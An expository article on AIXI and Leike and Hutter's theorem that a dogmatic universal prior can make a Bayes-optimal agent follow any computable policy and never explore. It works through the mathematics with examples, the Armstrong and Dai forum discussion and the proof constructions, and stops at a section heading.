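# Dogmatic universal priors and Bayes-optimal agents that never explore

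## Agents that plan with a prior over every computable environment

AIXI is a mathematical model of a learning agent, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. The agent doesn't know at first which world it is in, so it gives some prior probability to every world that a computer program could simulate. It revises these probabilities as observations come in, and at each step takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because the calculation ranges over infinitely many programs and no general method can tell which of them will ever produce further output. Theorists still use it as an idealised picture of a capable agent. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) calls it a foundational theoretical model, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as the upper bound of a formal measure of intelligence.

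The definition of AIXI does not fully specify the agent's prior. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any computable rule of behaviour, some permitted prior makes the agent follow that rule for as long as the rule's predicted reward stays above a chosen level. Under that prior, the agent expects zero reward forever if it departs from the rule. The same freedom in choosing the prior does very little harm to a system that only predicts.

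### Histories, policies and value

At each time step, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and data packets sent over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

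A *history* h is the complete record of actions, observations and rewards so far. A *policy* π is a rule that picks an action after every possible history. An *environment* ν is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history and the latest action. The true environment, the one the agent is actually in, is written μ. The theory assumes that only finitely many actions, observations and rewards are possible at each step, and very little else. AIXI's environments may react to something the agent did a million steps ago, and they may contain traps that the agent can never escape. Much of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, instead assumes that the latest observation contains everything the agent needs to know about the past, and that the agent can always get back from wherever it has gone.

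Rewards that go on for ever can add up to infinity, so the agent discounts them. Under geometric discounting, a reward that arrives k steps later counts γ^k as much, for some fixed γ below 1. The *value* of policy π in environment ν after history h is then

V(π, ν, h) = (1 − γ) × the expectation of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …),

where r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that follow h when π chooses the actions and ν produces the results. The factor 1 − γ keeps every value between 0 and 1.

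With γ = 0.9, a policy that collects a reward of 0.5 at every step has value 0.5. A second policy collects nothing for two steps, then receives either 1 at every step or 0 forever, each with probability 1/2. Its value is 0.9² = 0.81 in the first case and 0 in the second, which averages to 0.405, so the steady policy is better. If the first case had probability 0.7, the second policy would have value 0.567 and would be better. Discounting also limits how far ahead the agent needs to look. With γ = 0.9, everything after the first 29 steps contributes less than 0.05 to any value. Leike and Hutter also allow other discount functions whose weights have a finite sum, including one that drops to zero at a fixed time and so gives the agent a finite lifetime.

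### The universal mixture and AIXI

If the agent knew μ, choosing well would be purely a planning problem. Since it does not, it plans with a weighted average of all the *lower semicomputable* environments. A quantity is lower semicomputable if some program can print a sequence of estimates that never decrease and converge to it from below. The program need not indicate how far off the latest estimate is. This class contains every computable environment and some others.

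The larger class is more practical because a program can list all lower semicomputable environments by listing the machines that generate them. No program can list exactly the computable ones, because it would have to work out which machines never get stuck. The weighted average is also lower semicomputable, so it belongs to the class over which it averages, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Some machines on the list do get stuck, and the probabilities they give to the next observation and reward add up to less than 1. One can read the missing probability as a chance that the environment ends or that the agent dies. Leike and Hutter treat it as a technical device whose interpretation doesn't matter.

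Write ν(h) for the probability that ν produces the observations and rewards in h when the agent takes the actions in h. The *universal mixture* ξ is

ξ(h) = Σ w(ν) ν(h),

where the sum runs over all lower semicomputable environments. The weights w(ν) form a *universal prior*: each of them is positive, and together they add up to at most 1. After history h, Bayes' rule turns the prior weight of an environment into its posterior weight,

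w(ν | h) = w(ν) ν(h) / ξ(h).

An example with only two environments illustrates the update rule. The first has weight 0.9 and gives a reward of 1 or 0 on the toss of a fair coin. The second has weight 0.1 and always gives a reward of 1. Five rewards of 1 in a row have probability 1/32 in the first environment and 1 in the second, so seeing them raises the second's weight from 0.1 to 0.78. Ten in a row raise it to 0.99. A single reward of 0 would reduce it to 0 permanently. Each update scales an environment's weight in proportion to the probability that environment gave to what happened, so two environments that give the same probability to the history keep the ratio of weights they had in the prior.

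AIXI is the policy that has the highest value under ξ after every history. A policy with the highest expected reward by the agent's own prior is called *Bayes-optimal*, and AIXI is Bayes-optimal for a universal prior. The value of any policy under the mixture is the average of its values in the candidate environments, weighted by the posterior:

V(π, ξ, h) = Σ w(ν | h) V(π, ν, h).

The agent has to choose one policy for all the candidate environments, although the best action in one may be ruinous in another. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the calculation in a single line for an agent with a finite lifetime. The calculation alternates between maximizing over the agent's next action and averaging over what the environment might send back, until the end of the agent's life, much as a chess program alternates between its own moves and its opponent's.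 In this version, each candidate is a deterministic program, and the agent learns by discarding programs whose output contradicts the history.

Because its discounting is consistent over time, AIXI never changes its planned action for a history when it reaches that history. The prior and the discount function therefore determine all of its behaviour in advance, including what it will ever try, except for how it breaks ties between equally good actions.

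### How a reference machine sets the weights

The usual weights come from program length. A *universal Turing machine* is a computer that can imitate every other computer if it receives the right program, and the one that fixes the weights is the *reference machine*. Let K(ν) be the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine print the position of ν in the list of environments. This length is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, and the weight is

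w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)).

An environment with a 10-bit description gets about a million times the weight of one that needs 30 bits. Hutter connects this scheme with Ockham's preference for simple hypotheses and Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence. We can get the same mixture, up to a constant factor, by giving the reference machine random bits as its program, together with the agent's actions, and taking the probability that it prints a given sequence of observations and rewards. A particular n-bit program has probability 2^(−n), so short programs dominate here as well.

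What counts as "short" depends on the machine, since a program that takes 10 bits in one programming language may take 500 in another. The *invariance theorem* limits the difference. Suppose a simulator of the second machine takes c bits on the first. Any program for the second machine then runs on the first if the simulator is put in front of it, which adds c bits. Complexity on the first machine is therefore at most c bits higher than on the second, and no environment's weight is smaller by a factor of more than 2^c. Exchanging the machines gives a limit in the other direction, and neither limit depends on the environment. For sequences of symbols, Troiani and Murfet (2026) likewise state in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* that the universal distribution gives every string at least 2^(−ℓ) times the probability that any chosen machine gives it on random input, where ℓ is the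 length of that machine's code on the reference machine.

A constant factor can still be enormous. A simulator of only 100 bits already allows a factor of about 10³⁰.

### Why prediction survives a bad machine

Even a factor of that size does little harm to prediction. Ray Solomonoff's predictor, from the 1960s, uses the same kind of weights but takes no actions. It reads a sequence one symbol at a time and always guesses the symbol to which it assigns the highest probability. If some program of n bits generates the sequence, the predictor makes at most n errors, however long the sequence runs. Leike spells out the short argument for this bound.

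The probability that the predictor gives to the part of the sequence it has read starts at no more than 1. At each error, the predictor gives some wrong symbol at least as much probability as the right one, so the right one has probability at most 1/2, and the running probability at least halves when that symbol appears. The program that generates the sequence contributes 2^(−n) to the running probability at every stage, so the running probability can never fall below 2^(−n). It can therefore halve at most n times, which means the predictor makes at most n errors.

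If a sequence has a 200-bit program on one machine, the predictor built on that machine makes at most 200 errors. A predictor built on a second machine, where a simulator of the first takes 1,000 bits, makes at most 1,200. Changing the machine may shrink the weight of the correct hypothesis by a factor of 2^1000, but it raises the limit on errors only by the base-2 logarithm of that factor.

For random sources the predictor cannot hope to make finitely many errors, since nobody can foresee the toss of a fair coin. The comparison is then with a predictor that knows the true probabilities. If the informed predictor makes E errors on average, and the source has complexity K, Leike's bound on the expected number of additional errors is

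K ln 4 + √(2 E K ln 16).

The excess grows no faster than the square root of E, so its share of all errors approaches zero as E grows without limit. As before, changing the machine adds only a constant to K.

The choice of machine still matters over short periods. For any m, one can construct a machine on which every program is longer than m bits, and the bound then provides no guarantee about the first m symbols. Leike concludes that no finite-time guarantee can be independent of the machine, though in the long run Solomonoff's method succeeds even with a terrible choice.

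### An agent sees only the results of its own actions

The halving argument works only if the predictor sees the right answer after every guess. A predictor that guesses 0 then sees whether the next symbol was 0 or 1, and if the guess was wrong, the hypotheses that supported it lose weight. An agent sees what follows the action it takes, but not what would have followed a different one.

Two environments can agree about everything that happens after an agent pulls the left of two levers, but differ about the right lever, which gives a reward of 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. As long as the agent pulls only the left lever, both environments give the same probability to every history, so the ratio between their weights stays at its prior value. An unfavourable factor of 2^1000 in the prior would cause the predictor to make at most about a thousand errors. The same factor causes no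 error that the agent could notice, and it persists for as long as the agent avoids the right lever.

What a Bayesian agent does learn is the value of its own policy. For every environment μ in the class and every policy π,

V(π, ξ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0

with probability 1 as the history h grows, provided that π chooses the actions and μ produces the results. This is *on-policy value convergence*. Hutter proved a weaker form in 2005, and Leike's thesis has the version given here. The proof rests on μ having positive weight. While the agent follows π, the mixture gives every possible course of events at least w(μ) times its true probability. By a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins from 1962, the mixture's forecast of the entire future then merges with the true one: the largest gap between the probabilities that the two give to any future event shrinks to zero. A value is the expectation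 of a quantity between 0 and 1, so the gap between the two values can be no larger than that. No particular reference machine enters the proof, and the result holds for every universal prior.

The convergence guarantee requires the true environment to be in the class. This is a weak requirement if physics is computable. But AIXI is not itself lower semicomputable, so an environment that contains a second AIXI can fall outside the class, and Meulemans and colleagues note that the guarantee then no longer holds.

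The more serious restriction is that the same policy π appears on both sides of the formula. The predicted value of π approaches its true value, but that true value may be far below the best policy's. If another policy is better in the true environment but the mixture gives it a lower value, AIXI has no reason to follow it and may never collect the observations that would raise the estimate. A universal prior therefore guarantees accurate predictions about the actions AIXI takes, but in general not about the actions it doesn't take. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can have no counterpart to the invariance theorem, because changing the reference machine can change which actions the agent ever takes, and therefore what evidence it receives.

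## Why the fear of a permanent punishment stops an agent from testing an action

A Bayes-optimal agent that plans far ahead counts the benefit of information when it chooses an action, because the value of a test includes all the later rewards that a good result would let it collect. According to *From AGI to ASI*, AIXI explores only where it expects exploration to be useful, unlike agents that earn a bonus for novelty itself, and it stops once it is certain enough about its environment. But an agent can also stop exploring while it is still very uncertain, and so never find out what an untested action does, if it gives enough probability to that action leading to a punishment that never ends. "Fear" here means that probability.

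### Two actions, one of them untested

Suppose an agent has two actions, A and B. It knows that A gives a reward of 0.3 at every step, but it has never tried B. With probability p, B gives a reward of 0.9 at every step. Otherwise, the first use of B leads to hell, a state where the reward is 0 forever, whatever the agent does. The agent can find out which is true by using B once.

A constant reward of 0.3 has value 0.3, so that is what staying with A is worth. If B turns out to be good, the agent keeps using it and gets a value of 0.9. If B leads to hell, the value is 0. Testing B is therefore worth

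p × 0.9 + (1 − p) × 0 = 0.9p.

The agent tests B only if 0.9p is greater than 0.3, so p must be greater than 1/3. This threshold does not depend on the discount factor γ, because all three streams of reward start at once and stay constant forever, and discounting affects them equally. An agent that cares only about the next step has the same threshold as one that weighs the next million steps almost equally.

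Delaying the test does not help either. If the agent uses A for k steps and then tests B, the plan's value is (1 − γ^k) × 0.3 + γ^k × 0.9p. This is a weighted average of 0.3 and 0.9p, so whenever 0.9p is less than 0.3, every plan that includes a test is worse than never testing. With p = 0.3, an immediate test has a value of 0.27, while A has a value of 0.3. The agent therefore uses A forever, even though it assigns a 30% probability to B tripling its reward.

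The threshold depends on how good A is. If A gives a reward of a, and B gives a reward of b when it is good, the agent tests B only if the probability p that B is good is greater than a/b. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.9, the threshold is 8/9, so a 12% chance of hell is enough to stop the agent from testing B.

Patience can even make the agent more reluctant to test B. Suppose that B pays 0.9 on its first use whether or not it leads to hell, and that hell would begin one step later. Testing B is now worth 0.9p + 0.9(1 − γ)(1 − p), and the threshold for p becomes 1 − 2/(3γ). For γ below 2/3 the threshold is negative, so a short-sighted agent takes the immediate reward whatever it believes about hell. The threshold is about 4.8% at γ = 0.7 and almost 33% at γ = 0.99.

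### The same risk with a way back

Now change only what happens when B is bad. B pays 0, but the agent may return to A at the next step. A failed test then costs one step's reward. Its value is 0.3γ, because the agent gets nothing at first and 0.3 at every step after that. The agent tests B if

0.9p + 0.3γ(1 − p) > 0.3.

Collecting the terms in p gives

p > 0.3(1 − γ) / (0.9 − 0.3γ).

With γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 0.003/0.603, or about 0.5%. For several discount factors, the table gives the lowest p at which the agent will test B.

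| Discount factor γ | Bad B leads to hell | Agent can return to A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 33.3% | 4.8% |
| 0.99 | 33.3% | 0.5% |
| 0.999 | 33.3% | 0.05% |

Only an agent that ignores future rewards treats the two risks alike. For any other agent, whether a bad outcome is permanent matters far more than how likely the agent thinks it is. At γ = 0.99, an agent that is 99% sure B is bad will still test it if it can go back to A, while an agent that gives B a 30% chance of being good will not test it if B otherwise leads to hell.

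Punishments of a fixed length lie in between. If a bad B pays nothing for n steps before the agent can return to A, the threshold is (1 − γ^n)/(3 − γ^n). At γ = 0.99, this is 4.6% for ten steps and 24% for a hundred. For a more patient agent, with γ = 0.9999, the threshold for a hundred steps is only 0.5%. If the punishment eventually ends, a sufficiently patient agent will consider a test worthwhile at any p above zero. If it never ends, some nonzero values of p are too small to justify a test, however patient the agent is. The word "eternally" therefore matters when Meulemans and colleagues describe the dogmatic prior as a strong belief that the environment will eternally punish any departure from some policy.

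Leike shows that the value of the Bayes-optimal policy converges to the best achievable value if all the candidate environments are *ergodic Markov decision processes* and the agent's planning horizon grows without limit as it ages. Much of reinforcement learning assumes environments of this kind, in which the agent can always recover from a mistake and what happens next depends only on the current state and action. AIXI can't use this guarantee even if its true environment is ergodic, because its candidates include hells.

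Geometric discounting doesn't meet the second condition, since the agent always looks equally far ahead. Its threshold for a reversible test is small but never zero. At γ = 0.99, an agent with p = 0.4% stays with A forever, although it would lose only a single step by a mistake. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) has a similar example with γ = 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The Bayes-optimal agent has to try the uncertain action early in its life. But if it tries at step 100 or later and gets 0, it considers a later success so unlikely that it never tries again. A failed try lowers its value by 0.05 and a success raises it by 0.5, so a single further try is worthwhile only if the chance of success is more than 1 in 11. At γ = 0.99, a chance of more than 1 in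 101 would be enough.

### Why the probability never changes

An agent with p = 0.3 might seem to need only time. Evidence accumulates, and a false belief in hell should eventually give way. But using A gives the agent no evidence about B, just as pulling the left lever gave none about the right one. The hypotheses that B is good and that B leads to hell both predict with certainty that A pays 0.3, so by Bayes' rule the probability that B is good after a step of A is

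(p × 1) / (p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1) = p.

After a million steps of A, the agent's estimate is still exactly 0.3.

Making A's rewards random doesn't help the agent tell the hypotheses apart either. Suppose that A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, and that the agent sees 290 rewards of 1 in a thousand steps. Both hypotheses give this sequence the probability 0.3^290 × 0.7^710, so this factor cancels in Bayes' rule.

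The cancellation still works if the agent is unsure how good A is and learns about it from experience, as long as its beliefs about A are the same under both hypotheses. It learns nothing about B this way, but what it learns about A can still change its behaviour. If its estimate of A's reward falls from 0.3 to 0.25, the threshold for testing B falls from 33.3% to 27.8%, and an agent with p = 0.3 now tests B, even though its opinion of B hasn't changed.

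Taking B once would settle the question. A reward of 0.9 has probability 0 if B leads to hell, so observing it once would raise p from 0.3 to 1. But only B could produce that observation, and the agent's current belief keeps it from taking B.

People meet the same difficulty. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* mentions that one of its authors wondered as a child whether people could fly if they jumped from high enough. The child thought this unlikely and never tried it, but was bothered that the question would stay open and that never flying might be a huge loss. Not jumping was plainly right. But an agent makes the same calculation about a real cliff and an imaginary hell, and it may not be able to learn from safe actions which one it faces.

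### Armstrong's Heaven and Hell

In 2015 Stuart Armstrong explained Leike and Hutter's result on the online forum LessWrong with an example much like the one above. AIXI outputs 0 or 1 at each step in one of two possible environments, Heaven or Hell. In both, an output of 0 earns a small reward, say 0.01. An output of 1 earns the full reward of 1 in Heaven, but in Hell AIXI never gets any reward again after its first output of 1.

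Armstrong's condition is that the ratio of Hell's probability to Heaven's exceeds 1 divided by the small reward, which is 100 here. When this holds, AIXI outputs 0 forever, at any discount rate. The condition is slightly stricter than necessary. The value of outputting 1 is exactly the probability of Heaven, so AIXI prefers 0 once that probability is below 0.01, which corresponds to a ratio above 99. Both environments give a reward of 0.01 for an output of 0, so outputting 0 never changes the ratio. If AIXI is in Heaven, it receives a hundredth of the available reward forever.

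Wei Dai, another contributor to the forum, objected in the replies that an agent with this prior would soon find out that it was not in Hell. In the example, Hell gives a reward of exactly 0.01 for every output of 0, which the real world would be very unlikely to do. If the agent output 0 and received 0.5 instead, the probability of this particular Hell would drop to zero. A universal prior also contains hells that give 0.5 for an output of 0, but Armstrong's choice of prior did not raise their weight.

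A hell with random rewards would keep its weight longer, but not forever. Suppose it predicts a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 after each output of 0, but the agent actually receives that reward half the time. After 100 steps with 50 rewards, the weight of a fair-coin hypothesis relative to this hell has grown by a factor of about 6,000. A fixed hell can keep its weight only if its forecasts for the safe action happen to match the world.

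Dai offered a better version. It gives an ordinary universal prior a small weight ε and gives the remaining weight, 1 − ε, to a hell environment. As long as the agent keeps outputting "I am stupid", this hell produces the same distribution of observations and rewards as the ordinary prior. After any other output, the reward is 0 forever. The mixture is still a universal prior because every environment keeps a positive weight.

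While the agent repeats its sentence, this hell gives every observation the same probability as the ordinary prior does. If rewards of 0.5 make further rewards of 0.5 more probable under the ordinary prior, they do the same under the hell. The agent's observations therefore never shift the weights of the two parts of the mixture, which stay at ε and 1 − ε. Leike and Hutter use the same device in their proof for computable policies in general. Leike (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates it with a lazy policy, under which the agent does nothing at every step for fear of hell.

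Rewards never exceed 1, so the agent expects at most (1 − ε) × 0 + ε × 1 = ε from any output other than "I am stupid". With ε = 0.01, it repeats that sentence for as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.01 from doing so. Dai pointed out that giving the agent rewards of 0 could in principle make it stop, since the reward it expects from the sentence would eventually fall below ε. Dai also suggested that this might fail for a very small ε, because cosmic rays or quantum tunnelling could produce an occasional stray reward, enough to keep the expected reward above ε.

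Several readers compared the example to *Pascal's mugging*, in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff dominates a decision, and one asked whether AIXI could ignore probabilities below one in a billion. That would not help, because hell's probability is not small. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so hell can take away no more than the reward the agent already expects, and it needs a substantial probability to deter the agent. In Dai's version, that probability is 99% when ε is 0.01. A rule that discarded very small probabilities would not remove hell, and if ε were small enough, it would discard the ordinary prior.

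Another reader saw nothing wrong with the agent's behaviour, since always outputting 0 is the right choice for someone who really thinks Hell that likely. The decision is indeed correct given that belief, because an agent that gets 0.3 from A should avoid B if B carries a 70% chance of permanent ruin. Someone in the thread replied that the fault lies in the prior, since the choice of programming language can make Hell probable without any observation in its favour. Dai similarly concluded that a prior needs to be more than universal to be suitable for making decisions, and thought that similar examples could be built for other decision theories. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Dai had earlier asked whether Solomonoff's method is good enough for practical purposes, and whether the free choice of machine makes complexity subjective. Others in the thread proposed a training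 phase in which an operator forces the agent to try other actions.

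## How to build a universal prior that enforces any computable policy

Dai's example makes an agent repeat a single sentence. Leike and Hutter presented the general result at the 2015 Conference on Learning Theory. For every computable policy, they construct a universal prior under which AIXI follows that policy.

### The theorem

A history is *consistent* with a policy π if every action in it is the one π would have taken.

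Let π be any computable policy, ξ any universal mixture and ε any number above 0. Then some universal mixture ξ′ makes π(h) the only optimal action after every history h that is consistent with π and for which V(π, ξ, h) > ε.

The prior behind ξ′ is called the *dogmatic prior*, and π is the policy it enforces. Leike and Hutter chose the name because fear of hell makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary "dogmatic ideology".

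The value in the condition is π's expected value under the original mixture ξ, which may differ from what π actually earns. The statement doesn't refer to the true environment, so for each history that meets the condition, the prior determines the agent's next action no matter what produced the history. Because π(h) is the *only* optimal action, how the agent breaks ties doesn't matter.

With ε = 0.01, the agent is guaranteed to follow π as long as the predicted value stays above a hundredth of the maximum. How long that lasts depends on the rewards the agent receives. A smaller ε extends this guarantee to more histories, and the proof allows any ε above zero.

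### An environment that copies the mixture until the first deviation

The proof starts by defining one special environment, ν. It behaves exactly like the mixture ξ for as long as the agent follows π, and it pays 0 forever from the first deviation on. In terms of probabilities, there are three cases:

- If every action in h agrees with π, then ν(h) = ξ(h).
- If the agent first deviates at step k, and from step k on it sees only reward 0 and one fixed observation, then ν(h) is the probability that ξ gives to the first k − 1 steps of h.
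- Any other history has probability 0.

In the two-lever example, let π be the policy that always pulls the left lever. Suppose ξ gives probability 0.3 to the rewards 1, 0 after two left pulls, and probability 0.2 to the rewards 1, 0, 1 after three. Then ν also gives probability 0.2 to 1, 0, 1 after three left pulls. If the third pull is on the right lever instead, ν gives probability 0.3 to the rewards 1, 0, 0 and probability 0 to 1, 0, 1. The rewards are zero from the deviating pull onward, so the agent cannot collect one last reward by deviating.

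The proof needs ν to be lower semicomputable, since otherwise ν would not belong to the class over which AIXI averages. This is why π has to be computable. A program for ν compares each of the agent's actions with the action π would have taken. As long as they match, it outputs the same rising estimates as a program for ξ, and after the first mismatch it switches to hell. If π were not computable, the program might never determine whether the latest action was a deviation. It also couldn't start with a guess and correct it later, because its estimates can rise but never fall.

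The prescribed policy must be computable, which rules out AIXI itself but allows any deterministic control program that runs on an actual computer, however foolish its behaviour.

Since ν is lower semicomputable, it was already in the class, and the original prior gave it positive weight. On an ordinary reference machine that weight would be small, because a description of ν has to include a description of π. The construction only makes this existing hypothesis much more probable.

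### Adding the copy to the prior

The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

which for ε = 0.01 is 0.5ν + 0.005ξ. To show that ξ′ is still universal, Leike and Hutter use a short *mixing lemma*. Let ξ be the mixture for a lower semicomputable universal prior w, let ρ be any environment in the class, and let q and q′ be rational numbers with q > 0, q′ ≥ 0 and q + q′ ≤ 1. Then qξ + q′ρ is also a lower semicomputable universal mixture.

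In the proof, every environment gets q times its old weight, and ρ gets an additional q′. The new weights are positive because q and the old weights are positive, and they sum to at most q + q′, so they satisfy both conditions for a universal prior.

In the example, q is 0.005, q′ is 0.5 and ρ is ν. The weights add up to at most 0.505. If ε is irrational, one can replace it with a slightly smaller rational number, because any history whose predicted value exceeds ε also has a predicted value above that number.

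The weight of each ordinary environment is divided by 200, so one that had a weight of one in a million now has one in 200 million. This is small for a change of reference machine. It would raise the upper bound on a predictor's errors by log₂ 200, which is less than eight.

### The posterior weight along the prescribed policy

Now let the agent follow π for a while and look at what Bayes' rule does to the two parts of ξ′. For any history h consistent with π, ν(h) equals ξ(h), so

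ξ′(h) = ½ξ(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h) = ½(1 + ε)ξ(h).

The posterior weight of ν is its share of this total:

½ν(h) / ξ′(h) = 1/(1 + ε).

The posterior weight of ξ is the remainder, ε/(1 + ε). For ε = 0.01 the two weights are 0.9901 and 0.0099. (Strictly, ν also keeps a small share of its own inside ξ. The calculation counts that share as part of ξ.)

The result doesn't depend on the history h, just as it didn't for the agent that only ever used A. If ξ gives h a probability of one in a million, then so does ν, and ξ′ gives it 0.505 in a million. The share of ν is then 0.5/0.505, or 99.01%, however long h is.

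ξ still updates on experience as usual, and the forecasts of ν change in the same way. The agent can learn to predict everything that happens under π very well without changing its belief in hell at all.

### Staying compared with deviating

What remains is a comparison of two values. Values under a mixture are posterior-weighted averages, so for any policy σ that the agent might follow after taking an action a,

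V(σ, ξ′, ha) = V(σ, ν, ha)/(1 + ε) + ε V(σ, ξ, ha)/(1 + ε),

where ha is the history h followed by the action a.

If the agent takes the prescribed action and keeps following π, then ν and ξ predict the same rewards. The plan therefore has the same value, V(π, ξ, h), under ν, ξ and their average, and by assumption this value is greater than ε. The best plan that begins with the prescribed action is worth at least as much.

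If the agent deviates, ν predicts reward 0 forever, whatever the agent does afterwards. Rewards never exceed 1, so the ξ part predicts a value of at most 1. The best plan that begins with a deviation is therefore worth at most

0/(1 + ε) + ε × 1/(1 + ε) = ε/(1 + ε),

which is smaller than ε. Every plan that starts with a deviation is worse than staying with π, which proves the theorem.

With ε = 0.01, a deviation is worth at most 0.0099, while staying is worth more than 0.01. These bounds are close because both are limiting cases, and the gap can be much larger. Suppose the value under ξ is 0.3 for the left lever and 0.9 for switching to the right one. An AIXI with the original prior would switch. Under ξ′, switching is worth only 0.0099 × 0.9, or about 0.0089. Staying is still worth 0.3, about 34 times as much, so the agent stays with the left lever.

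The argument depends on rewards having an upper limit. Without one, the ordinary part of the mixture could predict a reward large enough to make up for its 1% share, and the threat of hell might no longer keep the agent following the policy.

The table shows how the figures change with ε.

| Threshold ε | Posterior weight of ν | Highest possible value of a deviation | Factor by which ordinary weights shrink |
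|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 0.333 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 90.9% | 0.0909 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 0.0099 | 200 |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 0.000999 | 2,000 |

The mildest prior in the table divides the ordinary weights by only 4, yet makes the agent follow any policy with a predicted value above one half.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis that accompanies a browser demonstration of AIXI and related agents, tests a dogmatic prior in a small simulated maze. The agent starts in a corner and thinks it very likely, but not certain, that the neighbouring squares are traps. It would lose 5 points per step forever in a trap, but loses only 1 point per step by waiting. A dispenser elsewhere in the maze gives 100 points at a time. The maze contains no traps, yet the agent stays in its corner for the whole run and never receives a positive reward.

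Mapping −5 to 0 and 100 to 1 puts these rewards on the theorem's scale. Waiting is then worth 4/105, or about 0.038, so a trap probability above 96.2% is enough to keep the agent in the corner, however good the rest of the maze is. The run illustrates the theorem more than it tests it, because the outcome can be calculated from the prior, but it shows that the effect can occur with finitely many environments and a computable agent.

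### One punishing version for each environment

The 2015 proof embeds a copy of the whole mixture in a single environment. This works only if the class contains its own mixture, as the class of lower semicomputable environments does. The class of all computable environments does not, because no program can compute a mixture that gives positive weight to every one of them. The environment with the embedded mixture would therefore fall outside that class.

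Leike's 2016 thesis avoids the difficulty by spreading the weight over punishing versions of all the environments in the class. Let ν now stand for any environment in the class. Its punishing version, ρ_ν, copies ν while the agent follows π and gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. If ν and π are computable, so is ρ_ν, and the mixture itself need not belong to the class. The new prior keeps a fraction ε of each environment's old weight on that environment and moves the remaining 1 − ε to its punishing version.

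Several environments can have the same punishing version. Suppose the left lever gives a reward of 0.3 in two environments, while the right lever gives 1 in the first and 0 in the second. If π always pulls the left lever, the two environments differ only in what follows a deviation from π, and the punishing version replaces that part with hell. For both environments, the result is a version in which the left lever gives 0.3 and the right lever leads to hell. This version is also its own punishing version, since it already punishes every deviation.

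The weights of all such environments have to be added. For a punishing version ρ, the new weight is

w′(ρ) = ε w(ρ) + (1 − ε) × (the sum of w(ν) over all ν with ρ_ν = ρ).

Leike's formula shows a single ν in place of the sum, but the new weights add up to 1 only with the sum. If the two lever environments have weights of 0.2 and 0.1, and their shared version has a weight of 0.001, the total is 0.301. With ε = 0.01, the first two weights drop to 0.002 and 0.001, while the shared version's weight rises to 0.01 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.301 = 0.298, so the total is unchanged. If the shared version received weight only from the first environment, about a third of the total would be lost.

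Nobody has to work out which environments share a version, which no program could do in general. One can go through the list of environments and credit each one's weight to its version as it comes up. The result is

ξ′ = εξ + (1 − ε)ρ̄, where ρ̄ = Σ w(ν) ρ_ν.

While the agent follows π, each version gives the same probabilities as its original, so ρ̄ agrees with ξ. After a deviation, every version gives reward 0, and so does ρ̄. ρ̄ is therefore identical on every history to the special environment of the 2015 proof. The two constructions lead to the same kind of agent and differ only in whether the prior puts the weight on one environment or spreads it over very many.

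The constants also change slightly. For ε = 0.01, the posterior weights of ρ̄ and ξ along π are exactly 0.99 and 0.01, the same split as in Dai's example in the discussion of *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*. A deviation is worth at most 0.01 and staying is worth more than 0.01, so the conclusion is the same.

The variant still requires the class to contain the punishing versions. A class of *bandits*, environments in which each reward depends only on the latest action, does not contain them, because the rewards in a hell depend on an earlier deviation. Reweighting such a class therefore cannot produce this dogmatic prior.

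### Imitating a policy in every environment

The theorem has a condition, that the predicted value stays above ε. Leike and Hutter remove it for a limited number of steps by choosing the threshold small enough, and they obtain a result about what the agent earns. For every computable policy π and every ε > 0, there is a universal mixture ξ′ such that any optimal policy π* under ξ′ satisfies

|V(π*, μ) − V(π, μ)| < ε

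in every environment μ, where both values are those at the start, before the first action. The environment may even be one that no program can compute.

The proof uses discounting. Two policies that take the same actions for the first k steps collect the same expected rewards over those steps. Under geometric discounting, all later rewards together contribute at most γ^k to the value at the start, so the two values differ by at most γ^k. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the smallest k for which γ^k is below ε is 459, since 0.99^459 is about 0.0099. An agent that matches π for 459 steps is within 0.01 of π's value, even if one then goes to heaven and the other to hell.

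To force these 459 matching actions, the dogmatic prior needs a positive threshold ε′ below the value of π under ξ after every consistent history of up to 458 steps. Each of these values is positive because, for any finite history, the class contains an environment with positive weight that reproduces the history and then gives reward 1 forever. With two possible rewards and nothing else to observe, there are 2^459 − 1 such histories, or about 10^138. Since this number is finite, the values have a positive minimum, and ε′ can be any positive number below it.

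The two epsilons measure different things and can differ greatly in size. Here ε = 0.01 is the allowed gap in value, while ε′ must be smaller than the value ξ predicts after even the bleakest histories the agent could meet. One of them is a run of 458 rewards of 0, after which the predicted value is very low. The best prospect might be an environment that gives reward 0 for 458 steps and 1 from then on. If its shortest description has 30 bits, the predicted value is at least 2^(−30), about a billionth, and it may be lower after other histories. A gap of 1% can thus require a prior that divides the ordinary weights by billions or more, whereas the theorem with ε = 0.01 needed only a factor of 200.

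In return, the agent's first 459 actions no longer depend on how well π does. The agent follows π even if every reward is zero, just as it would if every reward were one. The result also covers uncomputable environments, because the prior fixes an action for every history the agent could meet during those steps, whatever process generates that history.

The guarantee covers only the value at the start. From step 460 on, the agent may depart from π, and its value measured from that step may be far from π's.

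### A finite lifetime

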